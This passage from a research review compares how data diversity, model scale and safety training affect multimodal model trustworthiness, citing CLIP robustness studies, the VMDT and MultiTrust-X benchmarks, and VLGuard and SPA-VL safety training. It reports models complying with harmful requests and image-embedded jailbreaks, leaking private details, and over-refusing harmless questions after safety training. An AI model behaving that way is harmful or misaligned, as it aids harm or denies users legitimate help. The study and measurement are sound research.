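The published proof treats the eight seen combinations as eight independent equations for the eight unknown parts, but one equation is redundant because alternately adding and subtracting them around the loop gives zero. The conclusion still holds because the sums above need only seven equations. However, the pattern of combinations matters as well as the number. Suppose red and blue each appear only as squares and circles, while green and yellow each appear only as triangles and stars. The model has again seen eight combinations, two for each colour and two for each shape, but it cannot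 work out a red triangle because nothing connects the two halves of the grid. Variety helps here by linking things the model has seen separately, and a dataset could have many combinations without those links.

The theorem also assumes that features are already additive. Two combinations per value are then enough, but in the experiments networks developed strongly additive features only after seeing more than three quarters of the grid. This difference matters for real images. Ten attributes with ten values each give ten billion combinations. If features were perfectly additive, 91 well-chosen combinations would determine all the rest (one to start from, plus nine changes to each of the ten attributes). But a network that had to see three quarters of the combinations before learning such features would need 7.5 billion of them, too many for any dataset to cover in practice.

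Web data may not fill the gap by itself. Uselis and colleagues counted adjective-noun pairs in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and found that most of the possible pairs were missing. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" appeared rarely or never.

Encoders pretrained on such data did better than networks trained from scratch, but they still depended on varied examples afterwards. The team trained a small classifier on the features that existing encoders, including CLIP, produced for the abstract shapes. With CLIP, accuracy was 64% when the classifier was trained on a quarter of the combinations and 84% when it was trained on 93% of them. With a large encoder from the DINO family, which learns from images without captions, accuracy rose from 70% to 95%.

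Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that increasing data and model size was enough for standard networks to generalize to new combinations, provided that the training data sufficiently covered the range of tasks. With that condition, the two papers are compatible, even though their conclusions sound opposed.

### Whether diverse data simply contains the test

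A sceptic can explain CLIP's success by its training data, without assuming that it learned anything general. Its huge, varied collection of web images probably includes many sketches. If so, a test on sketches measures performance on familiar material, not robustness to distribution shift.

Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, raised a version of this objection about the measure of effective robustness. Accuracy on ImageNet is a fair baseline for models trained on ImageNet, but not for models trained on web data. When they also accounted for accuracy on test sets that resemble the other models' training data, CLIP-like models showed smaller gains in effective robustness.

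Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the objection in 2023 by deleting images. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training data. It correctly classified 69% of those with duplicates in the data, but only 35% of those without close matches.

For each test sketch, the team then found the most similar image in ImageNet and removed every LAION image that was even more similar to the sketch. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images and left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. A CLIP model trained on the remaining images scored 44.78% on sketches, down from 50.21%. This is the model in the numerical example above, and it is still about 31 points above the curve, so near-copies of the test images explain only a small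 part of CLIP's robustness.

But deleting near-copies leaves other sketches in place. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, the method removes similar sketches of dogs but keeps sketches of cats and chairs. Several of the same researchers returned to this problem a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, ambiguous or renditions (a category that includes sketches, paintings and clip art), and trained classifiers to sort the rest. In a similarly pruned version of the dataset from 2023, at least 6.4% of the images, or around 11 million, were still renditions.

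They then built a training set of 57 million natural images and compared it with others of the same size. They trained the same type of CLIP encoder on each set and removed images in the wrong style from the test sets.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
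| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Removing renditions from the training data cut CLIP's accuracy on them by more than half. The drop was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more natural images did not close the gap. The researchers concluded that CLIP does well on sketches mainly because its training data includes them, and that web-scale data therefore creates an illusion of generalization.

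This counts against the idea that varied data gives a model a general ability to handle anything new, but it strongly supports the more modest claim that a model needs examples of the kinds of images it will be given. Replacing under a quarter of the natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The benefit was specific to renditions, such as paintings and sketches. The model trained only on natural images was just as robust as the others to unusual photographs, such as those of objects seen from odd angles.

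Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, measured how much real generalization remains. They trained CLIP models on sets of comparable size that combined photographs with different selections of clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. They tested every model on sketches of the same classes, and only the last model in the table was trained on sketches of those classes.

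| Training images | Accuracy on test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs, plus sketches of other classes in the test's list of answers | 19.2% |
| Photographs, plus sketches of classes outside that list | 27.1% |
| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes in the list of answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes outside that list | 36.9% |
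| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on four other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though the model had seen no sketches from the sketch collection. This closed about 43% of the gap with a model trained on sketches of the right classes. Adding sketches of unrelated things closed 70% of the gap. Varied data therefore helps even without direct examples of what is tested, although direct examples still work best.

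The table also shows that adding sketches of only some classes made the model slightly worse at the others. Kempf and colleagues suggest that it learned a shortcut, assuming that any sketch must show one of the classes it has seen as sketches. This is the same kind of spurious correlation as cows and grass, and the developers would have created it while trying to make the data more diverse.

Transfer also depended on how similar the styles were. A model trained on all the styles recognised 50.7% of quick doodles when its training data included doodles of that class, and 1.7% when it did not. Kempf and colleagues found that the network processed doodles with features and connections that it shared less with other styles. Training on photographs of dogs therefore did little to help it recognise a doodle of a dog.

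These results explain the disagreement over CLIP. The 2023 model was trained without the closest matches to the test images but still had millions of other renditions, much like the model in Kempf and colleagues' table that was trained on many styles and unrelated sketches. It could combine what it had learned about sketches with what it had learned about dogs, whereas the 2024 model, trained only on natural images, had learned almost nothing about sketches.

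### What carries over to full multimodal models

These experiments tested whether a network picks the right label for an image, which is only one step in answering a question about it. None of them trained a full multimodal model. An encoder that recognises a sketch of a dog gives the language model better information, which should reduce some factual errors. But the language model can still describe a cat that is not in the image, and better recognition has no obvious effect on whether the model refuses a dangerous request or keeps someone's address private.

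Later training may also reduce some of the benefit. Fang and colleagues cite work by Andreassen and others, who found that effective robustness fell almost steadily as researchers fine-tuned a model on a narrower task. Developers of multimodal models often keep training the encoder along with the language model, as Qwen3-VL's developers did. Whether the robustness from varied pretraining lasts through this later training probably depends on how varied the new data is.

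Current models are less likely to have the particular gaps studied in these experiments. Training sets with trillions of tokens already contain plenty of sketches and paintings, so adding more would probably change little. The findings are more relevant to data that remains rare, such as unusual combinations of objects, scripts that few web pages use, or video from uncommon viewpoints. The grid experiments suggest that a larger dataset alone will not close those gaps, but they used one object and two labelled concepts at a time. In a street scene with dozens of objects, nobody can list the combinations, let alone check that the training data covers three quarters of them.

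The case for data diversity is weakest when comparing it with model size. Kempf and colleagues and Mayilvahanan and colleagues mostly kept the size of the encoder fixed, and the vision transformers that Uselis and colleagues tried had only four to eight layers. Their experiments show that variety can matter more than the number of images, but do not establish that it matters more than the number of parameters. Feuer and colleagues examined parameter counts in a survey of 650 existing image models. Only 86 had more than 100 million parameters, but they took 54 of the top 100 places for average accuracy under distribution shift. The 438 models with fewer than 50 million took 13. In the team's own training runs, extra parameters helped less when data was scarce, and with the smallest training sets they could reduce robustness.

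## The case for scale

Supporters of scale argue that models are untrustworthy in many cases because they lack ability. A model that can't make out a small object, follow the order of events or notice that a question assumes something false will give wrong answers. Larger models perceive and reason better, so they should make fewer errors and be harder to mislead. Zhang and colleagues make the first part of this argument, blaming the low trustworthiness scores of early multimodal models on weak perception and reasoning. *VMDT* suggests that scaling could be an effective way to make models resist tampered video.

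The evidence supports the argument for scale well on factual errors and less well on tampering. Larger models tend to do worse in tests of stereotyping and of one privacy risk, and size shows no clear relation to whether a model helps with harmful requests.

### Scaling laws for CLIP

Much of the early evidence comes from vision encoders. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained CLIP models with encoders of five sizes on 80 million, 400 million or 2.3 billion captioned images from LAION. They also varied the length of training, from 3 billion to 34 billion images seen, counting repeats. They then fitted a power law

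E = βC^α

where E is the error rate, C is the total computation used in training, and α is a negative number that determines how quickly errors fall. Ten times the computation multiplies the error rate by 10^α. For the LAION models on ImageNet, α was −0.11, and 10^−0.11 is about 0.78, so errors fall by 22%.

C grows with the size of the model, the amount of data and the length of training, so the law covers more than parameter count. Increasing only one of the three sometimes brought little or no improvement. With shorter training, the two smallest encoders did no better on 2.3 billion images than on 400 million, and the larger dataset helped only after the team extended training to 34 billion images seen. A larger encoder gained almost nothing from longer training on 400 million images but clearly improved with longer training on 2.3 billion.

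The training corpus mattered too. Cherti and colleagues compared their models with three OpenAI models that had the same encoder designs and a similar training recipe but were trained on a private dataset of 400 million images. The table converts their values of α into the percentage of errors that ten times the computation would remove.

| Test | Models trained on LAION | Models trained on OpenAI's data |
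|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 22% | 31% |
| Classifying images from shifted test sets | 26% | 42% |
| Finding the image a caption describes (MS-COCO) | 17% | 11% |
| Finding the image a caption describes (Flickr30K) | 35% | 21% |

Models trained on OpenAI's data improved faster with scale at classification, while those trained on LAION's improved faster at image search. Cherti and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's selection process had favoured images like ImageNet's, while LAION's filter, which kept images that closely matched their captions, suited search. They did not test this by varying the datasets. Three models are also very few for estimating a trend.

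In one comparison of individual models, changing the dataset came with a bigger gain than moving to a larger encoder. With the same encoder design, the OpenAI model found the right MS-COCO image among its top five results 61.1% of the time and the LAION model 71.1%. A larger encoder, still trained on LAION data, raised this to 73.4%. However, the LAION dataset was more than five times larger than OpenAI's, so the comparison is poor evidence about data diversity.

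The LAION models' errors fell about as fast on the shifted test sets as on ordinary photographs. Scale therefore made these encoders more accurate on unusual images, but the study did not establish whether it gave them any effective robustness.

### How VMDT measures the effect of size

*VMDT*, a benchmark presented at NeurIPS 2025, provides more direct evidence because it tests full multimodal models. The 19 video-to-text models it tests come from seven families. Fourteen are open, with 0.9 billion to 78 billion parameters, and five are commercial.

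The team looked for effects of size in two ways. It first calculated the correlation r between the logarithm of model size and each score across models from all families. It then fitted a regression of the form

score = c + a · log₁₀(N) + f

where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and f is a separate adjustment for each family. The adjustment absorbs whatever all members of a family have in common, so a depends only on comparisons within families. It is the expected change in score when a model has ten times as many parameters as another in its family.

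The developers of the five commercial models have not disclosed the models' sizes. *VMDT* used what it considered conservative minimums: 30 billion parameters for Nova Lite, 72 billion for GPT-4o-mini, 200 billion for Nova Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 300 billion for GPT-4o. The trends held under four other sets of guesses, which put GPT-4o at between 400 billion and 1 trillion parameters. However, every set put GPT-4o-mini at 72 billion or more, so *VMDT* did not test whether the trends would hold if it were a small model.

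The table compares the smallest and largest models in each family except Claude, which has only one. Higher is better in the hallucination column, and lower is better in the others.

| Family | Hallucination test: correct answers | Accuracy lost to tampering | Location score | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5, 1B → 78B | 38.2% → 66.0% | 4.1 → 0.4 points | 10.9 → 30.6 | 46% → 47% |
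| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B → 72B | 47.0% → 57.2% | 1.3 → 1.7 points | 25.0 → 43.0 | 48% → 47% |
| LLaVA-Video, 7B → 72B | 43.9% → 51.1% | 0.7 → 0.9 points | 9.3 → 20.5 | 51% → 51% |
| VideoLLaMA2, 7B → 72B | 38.3% → 46.4% | 1.8 → 1.1 points | 15.0 → 0.0 | 47% → 48% |
| GPT-4o, mini → full | 50.4% → 57.7% | 2.8 → 0.6 points | 38.4 → 60.6 | 19% → 13% |
| Nova, Lite → Pro | 41.2% → 43.6% | 5.4 → 5.8 points | 36.4 → 15.0 | 23% → 21% |

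### Hallucination

The hallucination test has 1,218 multiple-choice questions in four groups. The first group has ordinary questions that the team chose because other models had failed them. For the second, the team drew distracting boxes on the video, often with wrong labels. Questions in the third add an imaginary condition, such as that all wheels are helmets. Questions in the fourth are about things that aren't in the video, and the correct answer is "Not applicable to the video."

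The clearest result in favour of scale is that the largest model beat the smallest in all six families. Accuracy rose at every step up in size except from InternVL2.5-4B (52.3%) to InternVL2.5-8B (51.8%). The regression gives an accuracy gain of 11.1 percentage points for a tenfold increase in size (p < 0.001).

The result doesn't depend on the guesses about commercial models, because recalculating with only the open models gives a gain of 11.7 points. It also doesn't depend entirely on the InternVL2.5 family, which supplies seven of the 19 models, because the gain is still 7.7 points without it.

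The test counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a miscount of objects or a mistake about which one is on the left, which is a little different from the usual meaning of the term. The result is therefore good evidence that larger models answer difficult questions about video more accurately, but weaker evidence that they are less likely to make things up when describing a video freely.

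The claim that larger models are harder to mislead has less consistent support. On the questions about things that aren't in the video, the largest model beat the smallest in five of the six families. But GPT-4o got 27.3% right, compared with 36.0% for GPT-4o-mini, and InternVL2.5-4B scored 51.2%, ahead of the 8B, 26B and 38B versions. *VMDT* suggests that larger models may follow instructions more readily even when they shouldn't.

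### Tampered video

To test adversarial robustness, the team altered video frames in ways that people can't see but that cause a model to answer wrongly. It changed each colour value by at most 8 steps, choosing the changes that most disrupted one of three other models. It kept 1,523 cases in which that model answered correctly before the changes and wrongly afterwards, then tested the 19 models on both versions of each video.

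Within families, models lost about one percentage point less accuracy for each tenfold increase in size (p = 0.034). But the table shows a clear improvement in only two families, InternVL2.5 and GPT-4o. VideoLLaMA2 improved slightly, and in the other three families the largest model lost slightly more accuracy than the smallest. Without InternVL2.5, the regression gives an improvement of only 0.1 points, so the published trend comes almost entirely from that family.

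Larger models gave more correct answers about the tampered videos. The largest model beat the smallest in all six families, and the average gain was about 8 points for a tenfold increase in size. Most of that gain came from better general accuracy, since accuracy on the untouched videos also rose by nearly 7 points. The extra correct answers are useful to someone using the model, whatever their cause.

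The attack was also mild, lowering the 19 models' scores by an average of just 2.2 points, because the team had designed it to fool other models. A model could do well simply by processing images differently from the three models the team attacked. Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for image models. CogVLM and InternVL-Chat, which have unusually large vision encoders, resisted adversarial images better than most, apparently because attacks designed on other encoders transferred to them less well. An attacker who could work directly on a large model might do much more damage.

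### Finding where a video was filmed

*VMDT* tests privacy with 200 clips of driving in New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. It asks each model for the state, the city and the ZIP code, and combines the percentages of correct answers as

location score = (state + 2 × city + 4 × ZIP code) / 7

GPT-4o named the state correctly 99.5% of the time, the city 79.5% and the ZIP code 41.5%, for a score of 60.6, the highest of any model. The team counts a high score as a privacy risk, because people who share a video may not expect it to reveal where they were.

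Across all 19 models, larger ones tended to score higher (r = 0.544, p = 0.016). Within model families, scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points for each tenfold increase in size, but this rise was not statistically significant because the larger VideoLLaMA2 and Nova models scored lower than the smaller ones.

Both reversals come largely from missing answers. VideoLLaMA2-72B gave no answer to 97.5% of the questions, and Nova Pro gave none to 65%, compared with 3.3% for Nova Lite. The benchmark doesn't separate refusals from other failures to answer, so it's unclear whether these models withheld answers to protect privacy. In the InternVL2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL families, the score rose with every increase in size.

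Reading a street sign correctly helps a model answer honest questions, but it also helps the model work out where someone lives. Better perception therefore reduces factual errors but increases privacy risk. Noticing private content in a video requires the same ability, however, and the larger Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-Video models did better on privacy in Trust-videoLLMs. The apparent effect of size on privacy thus depends on the task.

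### Stereotypes and hiring

To measure stereotypes, the team used 2,824 videos of people introducing themselves and asked each model how likely the speaker was to have the higher-status job of a pair, such as doctor rather than nurse. The score is one group's average rating minus another's, so 0 means equal treatment. Most models gave men and older people higher ratings.

These gaps tended to widen with model size. The correlation between size and gap was 0.547 for gender (p = 0.015) and 0.655 for age (p = 0.002). Within model families, a tenfold increase in size widened the gender gap by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale and the age gap by 4.8 points. GPT-4o was an exception, with a smaller gender gap than GPT-4o-mini.

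Size may not be making these models more prejudiced in any simple sense. A model that gives everyone the same rating gets a perfect fairness score, and a model that rates people at random also gets one on average. Some small models may therefore look fair because they pick up little from the video. But a biased rating is just as bad for the user when it comes from a model that picks up more.

In a second test, models watched 2,000 clips and rated how likely each speaker was to get a job interview. The team compared these ratings with human ratings. Relative to the human raters, all 19 models favoured Black candidates over white and Asian ones. Within families, a tenfold increase in size widened the gap with white candidates by 2.5 points and the gap with Asian candidates by 4.2 points. This measure treats the human ratings as unbiased. If the raters had marked Black candidates down unfairly,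 a model that rated them fairly would appear biased.

Larger models did better on a third test, which *VMDT* calls "overkill fairness." Each of 184 videos shows two portraits of a historical figure, one accurate and one with the person's race or gender changed, and the model must identify the accurate one. A score of 0 is perfect, and guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4o had the best score, 0.332, and many models did worse than guessing. Within model families, a tenfold increase in size improved the score by 0.093. The test depends on historical knowledge, which larger models probably have more of.

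### Harmful requests

The safety test pairs 990 harmful videos with requests to describe them and to extend or assist the harm. GPT-4o classified each response as harmful or not, and human reviewers agreed with its classifications about 88% of the time.

Among the 14 open models, size and safety were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.094, p = 0.75). Each model complied with at least 98% of the requests, and the share of harmful responses ranged from 36% to 54%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the safest at 36%, while the 3B and 72B versions were at 48% and 47%. Fourteen models are too few to rule out a moderate effect, since a true correlation from about −0.5 to 0.6 is compatible with this result. But in the four open families, the share of harmful responses hardly differed between the smallest model and the largest.

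The commercial models were much safer, with harmful response rates ranging from 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 23% for Nova Lite. They are also probably larger than most of the open models, so including them in the correlation would have made size appear to improve safety. Commercial developers had done far more safety training, and restricting the analysis to open models avoids attributing the effects of that training to size.

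### Capability is not the same as size

Supporters of scale can also cite a result from MultiTrust-X, Zhang and colleagues' image benchmark. Across its models, overall trustworthiness had a correlation of 0.69 with general capability, as measured by MME and MMBench, two tests of general visual perception and reasoning. Squaring the correlation gives 0.48, so capability statistically accounts for about half of the variance in trustworthiness. Zhang and colleagues concluded that capability contributes to reliable behaviour without fully determining it.

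This supports the first step of the argument, that better perception and reasoning lead to more trustworthy answers, but it does not show that a model needs more parameters to achieve this. Better data or longer training can make a model more capable at the same size, and newer models often outperform larger, older ones. In MultiTrust-X, InternVL2-8B has an overall trustworthiness score of 62.2, while the older LLaVA-1.5-13B has 51.7. Within LLaVA-1.5, going from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters added only 3.2 points.

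The correlation also reflects causes other than capability. The commercial models near the top of the table are generally capable, but they have also had extensive safety training. Among open models released by outside developers, Phi-3.5-Vision has the highest trustworthiness score, which Zhang and colleagues credit to its safety training rather than its capability.

More detailed results suggest that capability helps with truthfulness, avoiding toxic output and recognising private content. Scores for these three tended to rise together, perhaps because all three depend on seeing accurately what is in an image. Most of the other scores were only weakly related.

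### What comparisons within families can establish

Comparisons within a model family are better evidence about size than a ranking like that of Trust-videoLLMs, because other differences between families can hide the effect of size. On *VMDT*'s hallucination test, InternVL2.5-4B beat LLaVA-Video-72B and VideoLLaMA2-72B, even though the larger model did better within both the LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA2 families.

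Models within a family also differ in ways other than size. The smaller VideoLLaMA2 model in the benchmark is from version 2.1, while the larger one is from version 2. As with Qwen3-VL, small models may also have learned from larger ones or have different vision encoders. A larger model also costs more to train on the same data, so these comparisons can't show whether extra parameters are a better use of money than extra data.

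The regression also allows a rough comparison between size and other differences between model families. At equal size, it puts InternVL2.5 about 17 points above VideoLLaMA2 on the hallucination test. The same gain from size alone would take about 34 times as many parameters. More varied training data could explain part of InternVL2.5's advantage, but so could more data, cleaner data or better design. *VMDT* did not measure any of these, so it can show that size helps, but not that size matters more than diversity.

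*VMDT*'s averages over its five dimensions are weak evidence for a general claim that trustworthiness improves with scale, even though the largest model has a higher average than the smallest in all six families. Two of the five scores, for hallucination and for tampering, are the percentage of video questions answered correctly, so the average gives a lot of weight to general ability. The fairness score also rises with size in five of the six families, even though stereotyping gets worse, probably because that score includes the history test, on which larger models improved more.

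The privacy score has the opposite problem, in that it rewards models for not answering. VideoLLaMA2-72B scores a perfect 100 for privacy because it answered almost none of the location questions. That score helps it rank third of the 19 models by overall average, even though about 48% of its responses to harmful requests were harmful.

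## The case that safety training matters more than either

A third view is that neither varied pretraining data nor a larger model determines whether a multimodal model refuses a harmful request, because developers teach refusal separately, after pretraining. A model can learn what a forged passport looks like during pretraining, but whether it helps someone make one depends on the examples of good behaviour it sees later. *VMDT*'s finding that safety does not correlate with size among open models fits this view, as does the overall lead of commercial models in *Trust-videoLLMs*.

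This claim is narrower than the other two, since nobody expects a model to get better at counting objects or reading a blurred sign by learning to refuse requests. But refusing also improves a model's score on many tests of fairness and privacy, for instance when a user asks for someone's password. Safety training can therefore raise scores on three of the five dimensions: safety, fairness and privacy.

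### How adding vision weakens refusals

The language model inside a multimodal model has often already had safety training in text. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that training's effect remains after developers add vision. They gave the same text-only requests to three language models and to multimodal models built from them. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model answered instead of refusing, before and after vision training.

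| Language model → multimodal model | Harmful requests | The same, with a phrase that presses for agreement | Harmful questions from a second test | Harmless questions that sound alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.3% → 6.5% | 69.4% → 78.3% | 9.5% → 26.5% | 74.0% → 91.2% |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.4% → 2.1% | 49.8% → 74.2% | 5.5% → 10.0% | 75.2% → 85.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat → MiniGPT-v2 | 0.0% → 19.0% | 7.5% → 22.5% | 3.0% → 16.5% | 68.4% → 88.8% |

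Every figure rose, including those in the last column, where a rise is an improvement because the questions are harmless (one asks how to "shoot a photo"). Vision training seems to have made the models more compliant in general.

Harmful material in the training data was part of the cause. A safety classifier flagged 247 of LLaVA-1.5's training examples, including explicit sexual material and insults to religions. Zong and colleagues removed these and retrained both LLaVA models. On the second test, the 7B model still answered 22.5% of harmful questions, far more than Vicuna's 9.5%. The 13B model's rate fell to 6.5%, close to its language model's 5.5%. Cleaning the data therefore helped, but even harmless vision training made the models refuse fewer harmful questions.

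An image can also weaken refusals while the model is in use. In one MultiTrust-X task, Zhang and colleagues gave models private details in text and then asked the models to repeat them. LLaVA-NeXT refused 51% of the time with text alone, 26% when an unrelated image came with the question and 1.5% when the image was relevant. The question was the same each time and did not depend on the image.

Training a model to refuse harmful typed requests also carries over poorly to requests written inside an image. When Zong and colleagues presented harmful instructions as images of text, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied with 90.4% of them and LLaVA-1.5-13B with 92.9%, even though the larger model was safer with typed requests.

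### Teaching a model to refuse

The simplest remedy is supervised training, which makes the model more likely to give a chosen answer to an image and a request. Zong and colleagues built a dataset for this, VLGuard, which has 2,000 images and about 3,000 requests with answers. It covers privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. The 977 harmful images each have one request and an answer explaining the problem. The other 1,023 images are safe and have two requests each, one harmless and one harmful, so the image alone doesn't determine whether the model should refuse.

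The researchers trained existing models on VLGuard together with 5,000 ordinary examples from each model's original training data. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this took less than an hour on two GPUs. The first three columns below give the share of harmful cases that the model did not refuse, and the last gives the share of harmless text questions that it refused.

| Model | Harmful text inside an image | Harmful request about a safe image | Harmful image | Harmless questions refused |
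|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.4% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 8.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.9% | 80.7% | 55.9% | 14.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with VLGuard | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 19.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B with VLGuard | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 22.8% |

Nearly doubling the parameters had a modest effect on two of the three harmfulness tests and none on the third. Safety training on a few thousand examples nearly eliminated the problem on all three, but it also roughly doubled the 7B model's over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Without the 5,000 ordinary examples, over-refusal was much higher, at 58.4%.

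These figures come from searching each answer for stock refusal phrases, so a model could score well just by apologizing a lot. A small blind evaluation suggests that the improvement was real. Human evaluators preferred the trained 7B model's answers in at least 93% of the harmful cases and were about evenly split on harmless ones. Attackers with access to a trained model's parameters could still make it more harmful, but it remained safer than the original.

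Preference training adds examples of what not to say. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from MultiTrust-X, introduced a dataset of 100,788 examples, each with an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The answers came from 12 models, and GPT-4V chose the better answer in each pair based on harmlessness and helpfulness.

They tried two training methods. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces those that score well. DPO (direct preference optimization) learns from the pairs directly, by minimising

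loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where x is the image and question, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Supervised training has only y⁺, so it never directly pushes the model away from a bad answer.

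LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 44.2% of SPA-VL's 265 test questions before safety training and to none after it, with either training method. The larger LLaVA-1.6-34B, without this training, gave unsafe answers to 22.6%. On a public test in which most attacks use images, DPO reduced the success rate of attacks on the 7B model from 20.5% to 0.6%.

Attack success rates from different papers are not comparable. On the same public set of plain harmful requests, the two teams reported success rates of 6.5% and 98.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B before any safety training, presumably because they used different prompts or scoring rules. Comparisons within each paper avoid this problem.

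### Eight remedies on one model

MultiTrust-X applied eight remedies to LLaVA-1.5-7B or used versions that others had already trained:

- RLAIF-V uses preference training, with feedback from an AI system, to reduce hallucination.
- VCD also targets hallucination, by comparing the model's predictions for a clean image and a corrupted one as it answers.
- FARE-CLIP and SimCLIP replace the vision encoder with one trained to resist tampered images.
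- VLGuard and SPA-VL are the two safety datasets described above.
- ECSO and ETA look for harmful answers while the model is in use and try to correct them, without retraining it.

Zhang and colleagues give two scores out of 100 for each dimension. The table shows the average of each pair and includes the larger LLaVA-1.5 for comparison.

| Model or remedy | Truthfulness | Robustness | Safety | Fairness | Privacy | Overall |
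|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.2 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 54.5 | 37.5 | 48.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.3 | 52.4 | 50.7 | 53.6 | 45.1 | 51.7 |
| 7B with RLAIF-V | 44.4 | 54.1 | 59.3 | 61.2 | 57.9 | 55.4 |
| 7B with VCD | 46.2 | 52.7 | 43.1 | 48.2 | 37.5 | 45.5 |
| 7B with FARE-CLIP | 40.4 | 69.5 | 52.1 | 50.6 | 38.7 | 50.2 |
| 7B with SimCLIP | 41.0 | 70.5 | 46.7 | 52.1 | 40.0 | 50.1 |
| 7B with VLGuard | 43.4 | 55.0 | 88.3 | 84.3 | 66.0 | 67.4 |
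| 7B with SPA-VL | 44.2 | 51.7 | 80.0 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 66.0 |
| 7B with ECSO | 45.1 | 52.6 | 60.8 | 51.0 | 45.1 | 50.9 |
| 7B with ETA | 45.1 | 52.8 | 72.8 | 53.5 | 53.4 | 55.5 |

VLGuard added 19 points to the overall score, while the extra 6 billion parameters added about 3. On jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's refusals, the 7B model scored 37.4, the 13B model 39.5, and the 7B model with VLGuard 97.6. On truthfulness, the larger size added 5 points and VLGuard took away 8. This comparison is good evidence for the third view on safety, but also against extending that view to trustworthiness as a whole.

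All eight remedies lowered truthfulness, even the two designed to reduce hallucination. RLAIF-V raised the score for basic perception, such as judging whether an object is present, from 66.9 to 74.6, but it also made the model easier to mislead. The replacement encoders raised the score for resisting deliberate tampering from 28.5 to at least 75. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these encoders pass less visual detail to the language model, which would explain the loss of truthfulness.

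Some of the apparent loss may come from the scoring. Truthfulness under misleading inputs fell by 8 to 13 points for every remedy, even those that don't change the model's parameters. Yet two of these, ECSO and ETA, each scored about one point higher than the original model on a single task with misleading images, and lost at most 1.3 points on a reasoning task. There is stronger evidence of a loss after safety training, since training on VLGuard data alone lowered the reasoning score from 61.3 to 50.8.

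LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023, complied with most image-based attacks before any remedy was applied, so it had a lot of room to improve. The same datasets would probably add much less to a current model whose developers have already trained it to refuse.

### What the safety examples contain

Further experiments on the same 7B model help explain these trade-offs. To see how much refusals contribute, Zhang and colleagues replaced VLGuard's safety examples with 2,000 preferred answers from SPA-VL, which contain fewer direct refusals, and kept the rest of the training the same.

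| Task | VLGuard examples | SPA-VL examples |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks in ordinary images | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| Resisting harmful text inside an image | 99.5 | 91.0 |
| Resisting jailbreaks that combine images and text | 99.6 | 57.5 |
| Declining to reveal private details shown in an image | 82.8 | 14.1 |

The model trained on VLGuard often apologized instead of answering when asked to point out a hazard in a harmless picture. The other model answered more of those questions but disclosed far more private information. So neither set of examples trained the model to distinguish reliably between requests it should refuse and requests it should answer.

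Adding ordinary examples recovers some of the lost ability. With 8,000 of them, the reasoning score rose from 50.8 to 59.1, still below the original 61.3. The model continued to resist more than 99% of jailbreaks that combined images and text. Using 15,000 examples brought no further gain in reasoning.

The form of the answers also matters. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a chain of reasoning before each VLGuard answer, leaving the images, requests and final answers unchanged. Trained on these examples alone, the model scored 55.0 on the reasoning task instead of 50.8, and its resistance to each type of jailbreak fell by at most 1.3 points. Wider coverage does not explain this gain, because the examples added no new topics or images.

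Preference training had advantages too. On SPA-VL data, a model trained with DPO resisted 77.9% of jailbreaks combining images and text, compared with 51.1% for one trained only on the preferred answers. The DPO model refused every request to reveal personal details from earlier in the conversation, while the other model refused 10.3%. However, Zhang and colleagues used an existing DPO model but trained the other one themselves, so some of the difference may come from the training settings.

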